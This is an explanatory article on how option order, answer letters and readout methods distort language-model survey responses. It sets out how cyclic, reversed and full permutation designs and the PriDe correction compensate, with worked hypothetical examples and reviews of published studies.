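# Option order and answer mapping in surveys of language models, and how permutation designs correct for them

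## How a survey is put to a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers now give these models opinion polls, values surveys and personality questionnaires, some to learn whose views the output resembles and others in the hope of finding a cheap substitute for human respondents. Most use multiple-choice questions because fixed answers are easy to count and to compare with people's answers.

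A model's choice can depend on the order of the options, or on the letter or number beside each one, as well as on what the options say. Researchers commonly correct for this with a permutation design. They ask the same question with its options arranged in several ways, translate each answer back into the words it stood for, and average the results. Researchers disagree about whether that average measures anything like an opinion, and much of the disagreement is about small details of the prompt.

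### One question taken apart

In early 2019 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a survey on misinformation that drew 6,127 responses. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned this survey and 14 others into OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions for language models. In the standard prompt format, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe it, one of the questions looks like this:

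```
Question: How much made-up news and information do you think is created by journalists?
A. A lot
B. Some
C. Not much
D. None
Answer:
```

The prompt breaks off after "Answer:" and the model supplies what comes next. Suppose it supplies "A". The researcher looks up what A stood for and records "A lot". (Pew's version also has a "Refused" option, which Santurkar and colleagues score separately.)

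The content of an option is the answer it stands for, here that journalists make up a lot of news. Its position is its place in the list, and its label is the letter or number with which the model answers. The answer mapping is the rule that connects labels to contents, such as A for "a lot" and B for "some". With two options, only two mappings exist. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses both for a question on affirmative action, with A meaning Favor in one version and Oppose in the other.

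In the usual prompt, the letters run alphabetically from the top, so the first line always carries A and the order of the contents determines which letter each one gets. A single ordering therefore cannot separate the effects of position, label and mapping. The table gives the content a researcher would record for three hypothetical models. One always chooses the content "A lot", another always chooses the top line, and the third always chooses the letter A.

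| Options from top to bottom | Model that follows "A lot" | Model that follows the top line | Model that follows the letter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A lot, B. Some, C. Not much, D. None | A lot | A lot | A lot |
| A. None, B. Not much, C. Some, D. A lot | A lot | None | None |
| D. A lot, C. Some, B. Not much, A. None | A lot | A lot | None |
| D. None, C. Not much, B. Some, A. A lot | A lot | None | A lot |

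All three models give the same answer under the ordinary prompt. Reversing the contents while keeping the letters in place distinguishes the model that follows content, but the other two still agree because A is still on the top line. Their answers differ only when the letters leave their usual places. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the letters in alphabetical order and moved the contents, which separates a preference for content from a preference for a label-and-position pair but does not show which part of the pair matters.

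Numbers in a survey can be option labels, which are part of the prompt, or scores that analysts assign afterwards, which are not. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, used World Values Survey questions with numbers as option labels. When they reversed a scale that ran from "1: Very important" to "5: Not important", the number 1 stayed at the top but now meant "Not important". Santurkar and colleagues assigned scores afterwards, counting A as 1 and D as 4 to measure distances along a scale.

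### Two ways of reading the answer

First-token readout takes the answer from the probabilities the model gives to the option labels as its next token. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives A a probability of 0.32, B 0.16, C 0.08 and D 0.08. These add up to 0.64, with the remaining 0.36 spread over the other tokens in the vocabulary. The researcher divides each figure by 0.64 and treats the results, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, as the model's distribution over the contents of the four options.

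After the division, the distribution no longer shows how much probability went to other tokens. Santurkar and colleagues found that the labels together received at least 30 percent of the probability on average, which they considered reasonable, but this means the distribution can reflect only about a third of the model's probability. Commercial interfaces add a further approximation because they return only the most likely tokens (five, in the case of the OpenAI models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues queried). If a label is missing from the list, both teams give it either the leftover probability or the lowest probability on the list, whichever is smaller.

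The alternative is to let the model generate text and then extract its choice. Rupprecht and colleagues ended their prompt with "Only answer with the label", but smaller models often added filler or explanations. To extract the label, they tried three language models and a text-matching pattern. On a hand-checked sample, the language models were right between 77 and 97.5 percent of the time, and the pattern made no errors.

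The two readouts can disagree, especially for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, whereas base models have only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model may begin with "My answer is" or start to decline, so the probability of the bare letter A as its first token describes a reply it would seldom give. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two readouts directly and found that first-token readout badly misrepresented the text answers of instruction-tuned models, was more sensitive to prompt format, and showed more bias towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports similar results, except that the two readouts were about equally robust where they agreed, which among the models tested was true only of Mistral. An order effect in first-token probabilities may therefore come partly from the readout.

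*Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes two compromises: restricting the model's vocabulary to the labels, and starting the reply with a fixed phrase and reading the probabilities after it. *QSTN* (2025) covers eight methods on ten open-weight models. It recommends against token probabilities and in favour of restricted generation, in which the model can write only a permitted answer. That recommendation is based on how well the output matched the answers of groups of American voters, not on how little the output depended on option order.

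First-token readout gives a distribution over the answer options from one query, whereas generated text gives a single choice, so researchers who want a distribution from generated text have to repeat the question. Rupprecht and colleagues asked each version 25 times, so the measured share for each option can change only in steps of four percentage points. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), the token probabilities for one-token answers may be close to the frequencies from many identical queries.

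Recording only a model's most likely answer discards the probabilities of the options. A model that gives "A lot" a probability of 0.5 and one that gives it 0.97 are both recorded as answering "A lot". Reordering the options could raise that probability from 0.55 to 0.95 without changing the recorded answer, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 might change it. Studies that count changed answers and studies that compare distributions can therefore reach different conclusions about how sensitive the same model is to option order.

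### Entropy and KL divergence

Two measures of these distributions recur throughout the literature. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. For options with probabilities p₁ to pₖ it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ).

The distribution above, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, has an entropy of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely options would give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Normalised entropy is the ratio of the two, here 0.875. It runs from 0, when all the probability is on one option, to 1, when every option is equally likely, so it can be compared across questions with different numbers of options. It does not show which option is most likely. In surveys of people, normalised entropy varies widely between questions. It is close to 1 when the US Census Bureau asks people their sex, and much lower when the bureau asks whether they gave birth in the past twelve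 months, because most answer no.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + … + pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ).

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the human respondents split 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. The last two terms are zero, and the divergence of the model from the respondents is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 bits. The model's divergence from a uniform distribution, 0.25 for every option, is also 0.25 bits. On this measure, the model is no closer to the respondents than to random guessing, even though "A lot" and "Some" together make up three quarters of both the model's and the respondents' answers.

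Divergence from uniform equals log₂ k × (1 − normalised entropy), or 2 × 0.125 in the example, so either measure can be calculated from the other. (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues print k instead of log k, apparently by mistake.) Rupprecht and colleagues use entropy to measure how consistently a model answers the same prompt when asked repeatedly, and KL divergence to measure how much its answers change when the prompt changes.

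KL divergence ignores the order of the options on a scale. If every respondent said "A lot", a model that always said "Some" and one that always said "None" would be equally wrong by this measure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved along the scale to match the respondents' answers. By this measure, the first model is one step away and the second is three.

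### What survey researchers already knew

The order of response options can affect people's answers too. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American household survey. Interviewers handed respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. About two thirds saw the standard order and the rest saw it reversed. In the first group, 65.7 percent chose honesty, third on the standard card, as one of their three, compared with 48.4 percent in the second. The share choosing good manners fell from 26.4 to 10.1 percent when it moved from the top of the card to the bottom.

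Krosnick and Alwin explain the effect using Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people settle for an acceptable answer when finding the best one would take more effort. Someone reading a card sees the early options first, thinks about them longest and may stop at one that will do. Someone listening to an interviewer has little time to consider each option before hearing the next, so the last one gets the most thought. Krosnick and Alwin tested only the printed card. Duffy, in *Response Order Effects*, reports that earlier options generally gain when people see a list and later ones when they hear it. The 1984 data also fit the satisficing account because the effect was stronger among respondents with less schooling and smaller vocabularies.

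The reordering moved the percentages by as much as 17 points, but it did not change the structure of the answers' underlying contrast between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity.

The standard remedy is to randomise the order of the answers for each respondent. Krosnick and Alwin point out that this turns the effect into noise in the totals but leaves each individual answer distorted. Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, found the bias in a field experiment on a freelance platform. With the answers in random order, clients picked the first one more often than the others, though the effect was small compared with that of the scale's wording. Pew makes an exception for scales such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which it leaves in order because the order gives respondents useful information. Unlike a human respondent, a language model can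 answer the same question under every ordering with no memory of the earlier ones, so researchers can average the answers of one model instead of averaging across many respondents.

Numbers on a scale affect people's answers too. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report a survey of 1,032 German adults who rated their success in life from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". On a scale from 0 to 10, 34 percent chose a value from 0 to 5. On a scale from −5 to +5 with the same words at the ends, 13 percent chose a value from −5 to 0. Schwarz and colleagues argue that the numbers change what the words mean, so that "not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0 and failure next to a −5.

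In *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales*, Sangster, Willits and colleagues found a smaller shift with seven points. In all seven of their student and faculty samples, more people rated their university above the midpoint on a scale from −3 to +3 than on one from 1 to 7. In one student sample, the figures were 92 and 84 percent. The difference was no longer significant when every point also had a verbal label, but that result comes from four questions in a single survey of Montana farmers and ranchers. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) found in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* that models that score texts are also sensitive to scale design. Renumbering a scale to cancel a bias may therefore change the question slightly, especially when only the end points have verbal labels.

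### Two meanings of "permutation testing"

A permutation design asks a question again with the options reordered, which some researchers call "permutation testing". But in statistics, a permutation test is a way to judge whether a result could be due to chance, and "shuffle test" is a less confusing name for it.

Suppose a model answers the question about journalists 50 times under each of two orderings, and chooses "A lot" 30 times under one and 20 times under the other. A shuffle test pools the 100 answers, randomly splits them into two groups of 50, and repeats this thousands of times. About 7 percent of the splits produce a gap of ten or more in either direction, so the evidence for an order effect would be weak. The test only regroups existing answers, whereas a permutation design changes the prompts and collects new ones. A study can then apply a shuffle test to those new answers.

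*Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) reports an example with human respondents that concerns question order rather than option order. The researchers used a Facebook survey that presented its questions in random order, and estimated how much the answers to each question varied with its position. They then permuted the question order in the data to see how large these estimates would be if position had no effect, and concluded that the actual effects were small, usually under 0.2 standard deviations.

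## How permutation designs are built

To build a permutation design, a researcher chooses a list of orderings and a rule for combining the answers. The rule is usually a plain average. For a design with M orderings, the adjusted response for a content o is

P̄(o) = [P₁(o) + P₂(o) + … + P_M(o)] / M,

where Pₘ(o) is the probability that the model gives, under ordering m, to whichever label stands beside o. If the model returns only text, the share of repeated answers that pick o takes the place of the probability. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, use this average as the baseline for a cheaper method of their own. The list of orderings determines the cost of the design and the kinds of order effect that the average can cancel.

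### Choosing the orderings

The most thorough design uses all K! orderings of K options, which means 24 prompts for a question with four options and 120 for one with five. Each option appears equally often at every position, and each pair of options appears equally often in either order. The number of prompts soon becomes unmanageable. If all 1,498 questions in OpinionQA had four options, one pass through the design would take 35,952 prompts, and asking each version 25 times, as Rupprecht and colleagues did, would take almost 900,000. The card of 13 qualities from the 1984 General Social Survey has more than six billion orderings.

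A cyclic design needs only K prompts. The researcher makes each new ordering by moving the top option to the bottom, and stops before the starting order recurs. With the contents numbered 1 to 4, the orderings are 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. Each content appears in every position once, so a model that always chose the top line would choose each content equally often.

However, rotation does little to change an option's neighbours. Content 1 is directly above content 2 in three of the four orderings, and contents 1 and 3 are never next to each other. If "Some" reads as a milder answer because "A lot" came just before it, most of that effect remains after averaging. The orderings 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132 would balance the neighbours too, also with only four orderings, because every content is directly above every other exactly once. Zheng and colleagues tried other sets of K orderings that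 pair each label with each content once, and these removed bias about as well as rotation did. But they used knowledge tests, where an option's neighbours may matter less than on an attitude scale.

Rotation also breaks up a scale. Rotating a five-point agreement scale by two steps gives "Neutral, Agree, Strongly agree, Strongly disagree, Disagree", the kind of scrambling that Pew avoids. Using one order and its reverse keeps the scale intact and takes two prompts. Each answer appears once above and once below every other answer, and all answers have the same average position, so a bias that grows steadily down the list roughly cancels. A preference for the ends or the middle of the list does not cancel. With four options, for example, the outer two answers are always at the top or bottom, and the inner two are always in the middle.

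When a five-option scale is shown in its original order and in reverse, the middle option is third both times. A model that holds a neutral view on everything and a model that always picks the third option would therefore both come out as 100 percent neutral. Under a cyclic design, the first model would still be 100 percent neutral, while the second would choose each option 20 percent of the time. This matters in practice because, according to *QSTN*, 67 percent of the models in an earlier experiment chose the middle category significantly more often when the scale had five points, and 89 percent did so when it had eleven. Reversal cannot show how much of this was due to the option's position. Researchers can also drop the middle category, but that changes the question.

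Random subsets of the possible orderings suit long lists of options, because the researcher can draw as many orderings as the budget allows. They balance positions only on average. With four independent random orderings of four options, a given answer has a 32 percent chance of never appearing first. Drawing new orderings for each question evens out the positions over a long survey but leaves individual questions unbalanced.

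*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) combines rotation with reversal, using the four rotations of the original order and the four rotations of its reverse. These eight prompts balance the position of each content and the relative order of each pair, though contents 1 and 3 are never adjacent.

| Design | Prompts for 4 options | Prompts for 5 options | Position of each content | Which of two contents comes first |
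|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orderings | 24 | 120 | Balanced | Balanced |
| Cyclic | 4 | 5 | Balanced | Unbalanced |
| Cyclic, forward and reversed | 8 | 10 | Balanced | Balanced |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | Unbalanced | Balanced |
| Random subset of R | R | R | Balanced on average | Balanced on average |

### One question through a cyclic design

For the earlier question about made-up news, another hypothetical model might give these probabilities to the four letters. Each row is one prompt, in which the letters appear in their usual order from top to bottom.

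| Contents beside A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D | Likeliest letter | Its content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot, Some, Not much, None | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.067 | A | A lot |
| Some, Not much, None, A lot | 0.462 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.385 | A | Some |
| Not much, None, A lot, Some | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.273 | C | A lot |
| None, A lot, Some, Not much | 0.182 | 0.455 | 0.273 | 0.091 | B | A lot |

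To get the adjusted response for "A lot", the researcher averages its probabilities across the four rows of the table. "A lot" is beside A in the first row, D in the second, C in the third and B in the fourth, with probabilities of 0.667, 0.385, 0.455 and 0.455, which average 0.490. The same calculation gives 0.302 for "Some" and 0.104 each for "Not much" and "None". The ordinary prompt alone gives 0.667 for "A lot", nearly 18 percentage points higher than the adjusted response.

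If the model returned only letters, its answers would be A, A, C and B, which translate to "A lot", "Some", "A lot" and "A lot". The adjusted response would be 0.75 for "A lot", 0.25 for "Some" and 0 for the other two options. The question would also count towards the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen content changes with the ordering.

Counting only the letters a model chooses can leave a question undecided. Khan and colleagues describe a small model, compressed to save memory, that was asked which items would be most useful in a power failure. It answered A under all four rotations, so a count of its answers would have produced a four-way tie. When they averaged the probabilities instead, the correct answer (flashlights and batteries) came first with 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up. They selected the example by a rule that required the average to be right, so it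 shows that averaging can resolve a tie correctly, but not how often it does.

Besides the plain average, Khan and colleagues tried combining the answers by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and by majority vote. In the compressed models, the three methods differed in accuracy by about half a point or less. The choice matters more for a survey, because a majority vote leaves no distribution to compare with people's answers.

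In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) used the cyclic design to give 18 models 1,053 four-option test questions. They prompted each model four times per question and averaged the letter probabilities. This took about 76,000 prompts, whereas using all 24 orderings would have taken about 455,000.

### Moving the labels separately from the positions

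These designs all keep A on the top line, so even a cyclic one cancels a preference for a letter or a position without showing which it was. To separate the two, the researcher has to shuffle the letters independently of the contents. Two options allow four combinations:

| Top line | Bottom line |
|---|---|
| A. Favor | B. Oppose |
| A. Oppose | B. Favor |
| B. Favor | A. Oppose |
| B. Oppose | A. Favor |

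With K options there are K! orders for the contents and K! for the letters, so there are K! × K! combinations. Four options give 576 and five give 14,400. Rotating the contents and the letters separately reduces this to K × K, or 16 prompts for four options, and each option's content still appears once with every pairing of position and letter. However, prompts with letters out of order are stranger. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, its accuracy fell from 67.2 to 63.9 percent on one knowledge test and from 84.3 to 80.3 percent on another. Researchers can't detect a similar loss in a survey, because surveys have no accuracy score.

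Many researchers settle for reversing the answer mapping. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* does this with an explicit legend, which the researcher prints above the question in every message to the model. One question asks whether "only a few or many" white people dislike black people. Its two legends are:

```
A = A few
B = Many
```

and

```
A = Many
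B = A few
```

The researcher gives the two versions equal weight in the average. The legend states what each letter means, so the model doesn't have to infer it. The meanings swap lines when they swap letters, so A is always on top and the design covers only the first two of the four combinations. The question also names "a few" before "many" in both versions.

The audit, which concerned question order rather than option order, tested whether the chance that a model gives different answers to two related questions stays the same when the questions are swapped. On 4 of the 13 question pairs with lettered answers, the verdict depended on which letter stood for which answer. For another pair, the chance of different answers was 56 percentage points lower in the first question order than in the second under one mapping, and 92 points higher under the other. Averaging the two gives a difference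 of 18 points higher, which describes neither result. Reporting the result for each mapping alongside the average requires no extra data and reveals such cases. The audit covered only one small model, Qwen3-4B, so the share of affected questions may be very different for other models.

### PriDe, a cheaper correction

A cyclic design multiplies the cost of a survey by K. Zheng and colleagues proposed a way to avoid most of this, called PriDe, which estimates a model's liking for each label from a few questions and removes it from the rest. It assumes that the probability of a label is the product of two terms:

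P(label d) = prior(d) × content(o) / Z.

Here prior(d) is the weight the model gives label d regardless of the option beside it, content(o) is the weight it gives the option's content, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table above comes from a model that fits this formula exactly, with a prior of 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter, and content terms of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. In the first row, A gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, B gets 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and C and D each get 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.30, gives the probabilities in that row.

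To recover the prior, the researcher averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Each letter is paired with each content once, so the content terms add the same amount to every letter's average, and any remaining difference must come from the prior. In the example, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of each column, which is 0.318 for A and 0.159 for B, C and D. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

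To save prompts, the researcher runs the cyclic design on only about 5 percent of the questions, averages the priors, and asks every other question once. The researcher then divides the letter probabilities from each single answer by the average prior and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives the corrected distribution. For the first row of the table, the divisions are 0.667/0.4, 0.200/0.2, 0.067/0.2 and 0.067/0.2, and the results rescale to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A thousand four-option questions take 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 prompts, compared with 4,000 for the cyclic design and 24,000 for the full one.

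The plain average in the same example was 0.490, 0.302, 0.104 and 0.104, which is close to the content terms but a little flatter. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging over rotations also made the distributions of real models noticeably flatter, and sometimes changed answers that the model had given with high confidence. PriDe mostly changed answers where the top options already had similar probabilities.

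PriDe assumes that, for a given question, neither the content term nor the prior depends on the order of the options. Reusing the prior also assumes that it is similar from one question to the next. Because the letters stay in their usual places, the estimated prior combines letter bias with position bias, which is harmless if the aim is only to remove both. On 20 models and three knowledge tests, PriDe reduced bias at least as well as the permutation designs when the computing budget was small. A prior estimated in one subject area also worked in others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

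Estimating the prior from a sample of questions is harder for surveys. The knowledge tests had more than a thousand questions each, so even 2 percent of one gave a stable estimate, but 5 percent of a 50-item personality questionnaire is two or three items. A questionnaire may also mix agreement scales, yes-or-no questions and lists, and these experiments don't show that one prior would work for all of them. For a short questionnaire, the cyclic design takes so little computation that reducing it is hardly worth the extra assumptions.

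The method also needs probabilities, so it can't be applied directly when a company's interface returns only the letter "A". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial interfaces rarely expose these probabilities and concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for models that return just text. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the probabilities can be estimated by repeated sampling. Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, drawing 100 answers per prompt. At that rate, however, the 1,150 prompts require 115,000 answers, far more than a cyclic design with one answer per ordering. A letter that never appears in the sample also has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is undefined, so the researcher has to add a small value by hand.

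Ok, Park and Lee (2026) found in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that PriDe and averaging also correct different things. In a balanced design, a model that always chooses the same content for a question uses every letter equally often, so any unevenness in its letters must come from questions that flip, meaning that the chosen content changes with the order. Ok and colleagues prove that this unevenness, measured as the standard deviation of the letters' shares, equals the flip rate times the positional skew, which is how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions fall on the letters. Across 41 models and 12 knowledge tests, dividing out a prior mainly lowered the skew and left almost all the flips. Multiplying each content's probabilities under an ordering and its reverse removed about a third of the flips. Applying the prior correction and then the multiplication reduced both skew and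 flips.

### What a smaller set of orderings misses

Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, ran all K! orderings on ten models and 17 knowledge tasks, so designs with fewer orderings can be checked against the full one. For each model and task, they calculated the share of questions on which at least one ordering changed the answer. They then measured how well the same share from a smaller set of orderings predicted the full-set share, using R², the proportion of the variation in the full-set shares that the smaller-set shares account for.

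| Orderings used | R² with the rate from all K! orderings |
|---|---|
| Cyclic | 0.953 |
| K random orderings | 0.941 |
| One order and its reverse | 0.829 |
| Two random orderings | 0.479 |

Rotation is barely better here than the same number of random orderings, so for detecting unstable answers, the number of orderings seems to matter more than their exact balance. When there are only two orderings, which two are used matters a great deal. The figure for two random orderings comes from a single draw, and when Goliakova and colleagues drew 100 pairs, the measured rates varied widely.

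Even when R² is high, the cyclic rate can be lower than the full rate, because some questions may flip only in the full design. It can't be higher, since any question that flips in a cyclic design also flips in the full one. The cyclic rate can still rank models by stability very well.

In the same experiment, the probability of the correct answer, averaged over many questions, hardly changed with the choice of orderings, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. For the same reason, a survey score that sums dozens of items may need few orderings, while a claim about a model's answer to one question needs more.

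Khan and colleagues measured how much option order still affects answers to individual questions after a complete cyclic design. They compared the average over the four forward rotations with the average over the four reversed ones, using two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. With one ordering from each set, the answers differed 42 and 28 percent of the time. After averaging all four in each set, they still differed on 19 and 15 percent of questions. Each option had appeared in every position in both sets, so a simple preference for a letter or position should largely have cancelled. The remaining difference must depend on something rotation doesn't change, such as which options come before which. A four-option question has six different cycles, and for these models the choice of cycle would change a fair number of answers.

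### Spending a fixed budget

For most surveys, money is better spent on running a question with its options in different orders than on repeating it in one order. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which Peiyi Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two answers was better. Six judgments with the answers in one order agreed with human judges 60.9 percent of the time. Splitting the six between both orders raised agreement to 62.5 percent at the same price. For ChatGPT, agreement rose from 55.6 to 58.7 percent. The gains are small and the task is not a survey, but the same reasoning applies to surveys. Repeating a prompt averages out the randomness of sampling but doesn't reduce the order effect.

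Didenko and colleagues nevertheless kept a fixed order in their own benchmark, which asks 20 models to choose between two defensible courses of action. They ran each item at least 30 times at temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely token and the answers hardly vary. The answer that raises a model's score was the second option on 129 of the 141 items where they could identify that answer automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score higher whatever its values. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but no record survives of its size or the models involved. Fifteen runs in each order, instead of 30 in one, would have shown whether order affected the results without adding any runs. The researchers now plan to rerun some of the models with both orders.

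People who run models on their own machines can also store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits each. Each pass through the model then reads less data but is less exact. In November 2026, Khan and colleagues asked whether, for a fixed amount of data read, it is better to have more precision or more orderings. A pass with 6-bit weights reads 0.39 times as much data as one with ordinary 16-bit weights, and it lost no accuracy on their four knowledge tests. Two orderings at 6 bits therefore read 0.78 times as much data as one ordering at 16 bits, and they were 4.1 points more accurate for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger. Four orderings at 4 bits read 1.06 times as much data as the single 16-bit pass and only matched its accuracy.

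Their rule is to use 6-bit weights and the rest of the budget for up to four orderings, or to use 4-bit weights and one ordering if the budget is below 0.39 units. Much of the benefit comes from the second ordering, which added 3.5 and 3.2 points of accuracy at 16 bits, while the third and fourth together added only about 1.8 and 0.6 more. These numbers come from two very small models and simulated compression, and better compression methods would probably make 4 bits more attractive. The budget unit also assumes that the orderings run one after another. If the machine processes them together, it reads the weights once for all of them, and the extra orderings add almost nothing to the total.

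The accuracy gains don't matter for surveys, but the stability gains may carry over. With one ordering at 16 bits, the chance of a different answer under another set of orderings was 42 percent in the smaller model and 28 percent in the larger. With two orderings at 6 bits, it fell to 31 and 20 percent.

Researchers can use QSTN, a free Python package, to shuffle or reverse the answer options and the questions, swap one set of labels for another (A/B/C, 1/2/3 or i/ii/iii), and extract the answers from the output. A basic survey takes three function calls, and people who do not program can use a graphical interface. For models on the user's own hardware, the package processes prompts in batches and reuses the computation for any opening text they share, which suits permutation designs because the orderings of a question usually differ only from the first option onwards. It can also ask each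 question in a fresh conversation, so that the prompt does not include the model's answers under earlier orderings. Shuffling and reversing do not guarantee that each option appears in each position equally often, so researchers who want exact balance still have to check the list of orderings.

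## The view that survey answers are mostly products of order and labels

The most sceptical view is that a model's survey response means very little, even after a permutation design has balanced out position and label. On this view, the model's ordinary answers depend mainly on the order of the options and the letters beside them, and averaging out those influences leaves a distribution close to random guessing. If such a model seems to resemble one group of people more than another, the reason lies in how the groups answered.

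The main evidence for this view comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who released their study in 2023 and presented the final version at NeurIPS in 2024.

### The census experiment

They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The questions cover sex, age, schooling, health insurance, marital status, work, income and similar facts. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters and included GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

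They first tested base models with the options in the survey's own order. People split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. A model that responded to the content of the options should therefore spread its answers much less evenly on the second question than on the first. But each model's answers had about the same entropy on both questions, and on the rest of the questionnaire. Entropy depended far more on the model than on the question, and larger models generally gave more even answers.

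To find out why, the researchers shuffled the contents and measured each model's A-bias:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/K.

A-bias is P(A) − 1/K, where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the letter A, averaged over the orderings, and K is the number of options. On a question with two options, a model that always answers A has an A-bias of 0.5, one that never does has −0.5, and one that follows only the content has 0. All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, which often answered A almost regardless of the question. This explains the low entropy of the small models' answers. The instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as the base models.

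A-bias can reverse a conclusion. GPT-2 appears to describe a population with too many men when the answers are in the survey's original order, but too many women when the two answers are swapped. Swapping them doesn't show whether the letter A or the first position causes the bias, though a further experiment suggested that the letter mattered more.

The researchers then calculated adjusted responses. For questions with up to six options, they used every ordering, up to 720 prompts per question. For longer lists, they used at most 5,000 orderings, a small fraction of the 362,880 possible for the nine-option question about race. Because of the cost, they limited OpenAI's models to 50 orderings per question, fewer than half of the 120 possible for even a five-option question.

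After this adjustment, base models of every size had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, so entropy was no longer linked to size. Apart from order and label effects, the base models' answers barely depended on the questions.

Instruction-tuned models gave adjusted responses that varied much more from question to question, so the content of the options must have had some influence. But the entropy of these responses was still generally higher than that of the census answers, and moving away from uniform did not consistently bring them closer to the human answers. Measured by average KL divergence, every model was closer to a uniform distribution than to the whole US population or any of the 50 states. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the divergence from the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its adjusted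 response was nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

That last count is a demanding test, however. Suppose that 95 percent of people answer "No" to the question about giving birth. By KL divergence, a model counts as closer to the population than to uniform only if it gives "No" a probability above about 78 percent. A model that chose "No" 70 percent of the time, averaged over both orders, would clearly favor that answer for its content but would still count as closer to uniform. The GPT-4 figure is therefore good evidence that the model's answers do not match the population's, but weaker evidence that it ignores the content of the options. The base-model result does not have this problem, because it rests on the models' entropy alone.

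The researchers also had each model fill in the whole questionnaire, with a summary of its earlier answers in the prompt. They collected 100,000 completed questionnaires per model, or 500 for GPT-4, and trained a classifier to tell them from real census responses. The classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50 percent, even when the researchers randomised the option order. But it could use any difference between the two, including combinations of answers that no real person would give, so this test does not show how much of the mismatch came from order.

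### Why a model with uniform answers seems to represent someone

The wider argument is about what happens when a researcher compares such a model with groups of people. Santurkar and colleagues measured the match between a model and a group with an alignment score,

alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers and N is the number of options. They averaged it over all the questions. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they are as far apart as the scale allows.

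We can compare three hypothetical groups with a model that gives each of the four answers about made-up news a probability of 0.25.

| Group | A lot | Some | Not much | None | Alignment with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "A lot" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Mostly "None" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Divided | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The first two groups hold opposite opinions and get the same score. The third scores much higher because its members disagree with one another. Every model with uniform answers would get these three scores, whatever its developers had trained it on. A researcher who looked only at the last column might wrongly conclude that the model shares the divided group's outlook, and might look for the reason in its training data.

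This score favors groups whose answers are evenly spread, but on an ordered scale it also favors groups that tend to avoid the ends, because a uniform model is nearer to people who choose the middle answers. A group in which everybody said "Some" would score 0.67 and one in which everybody said "A lot" would score 0.50, although both have an entropy of zero.

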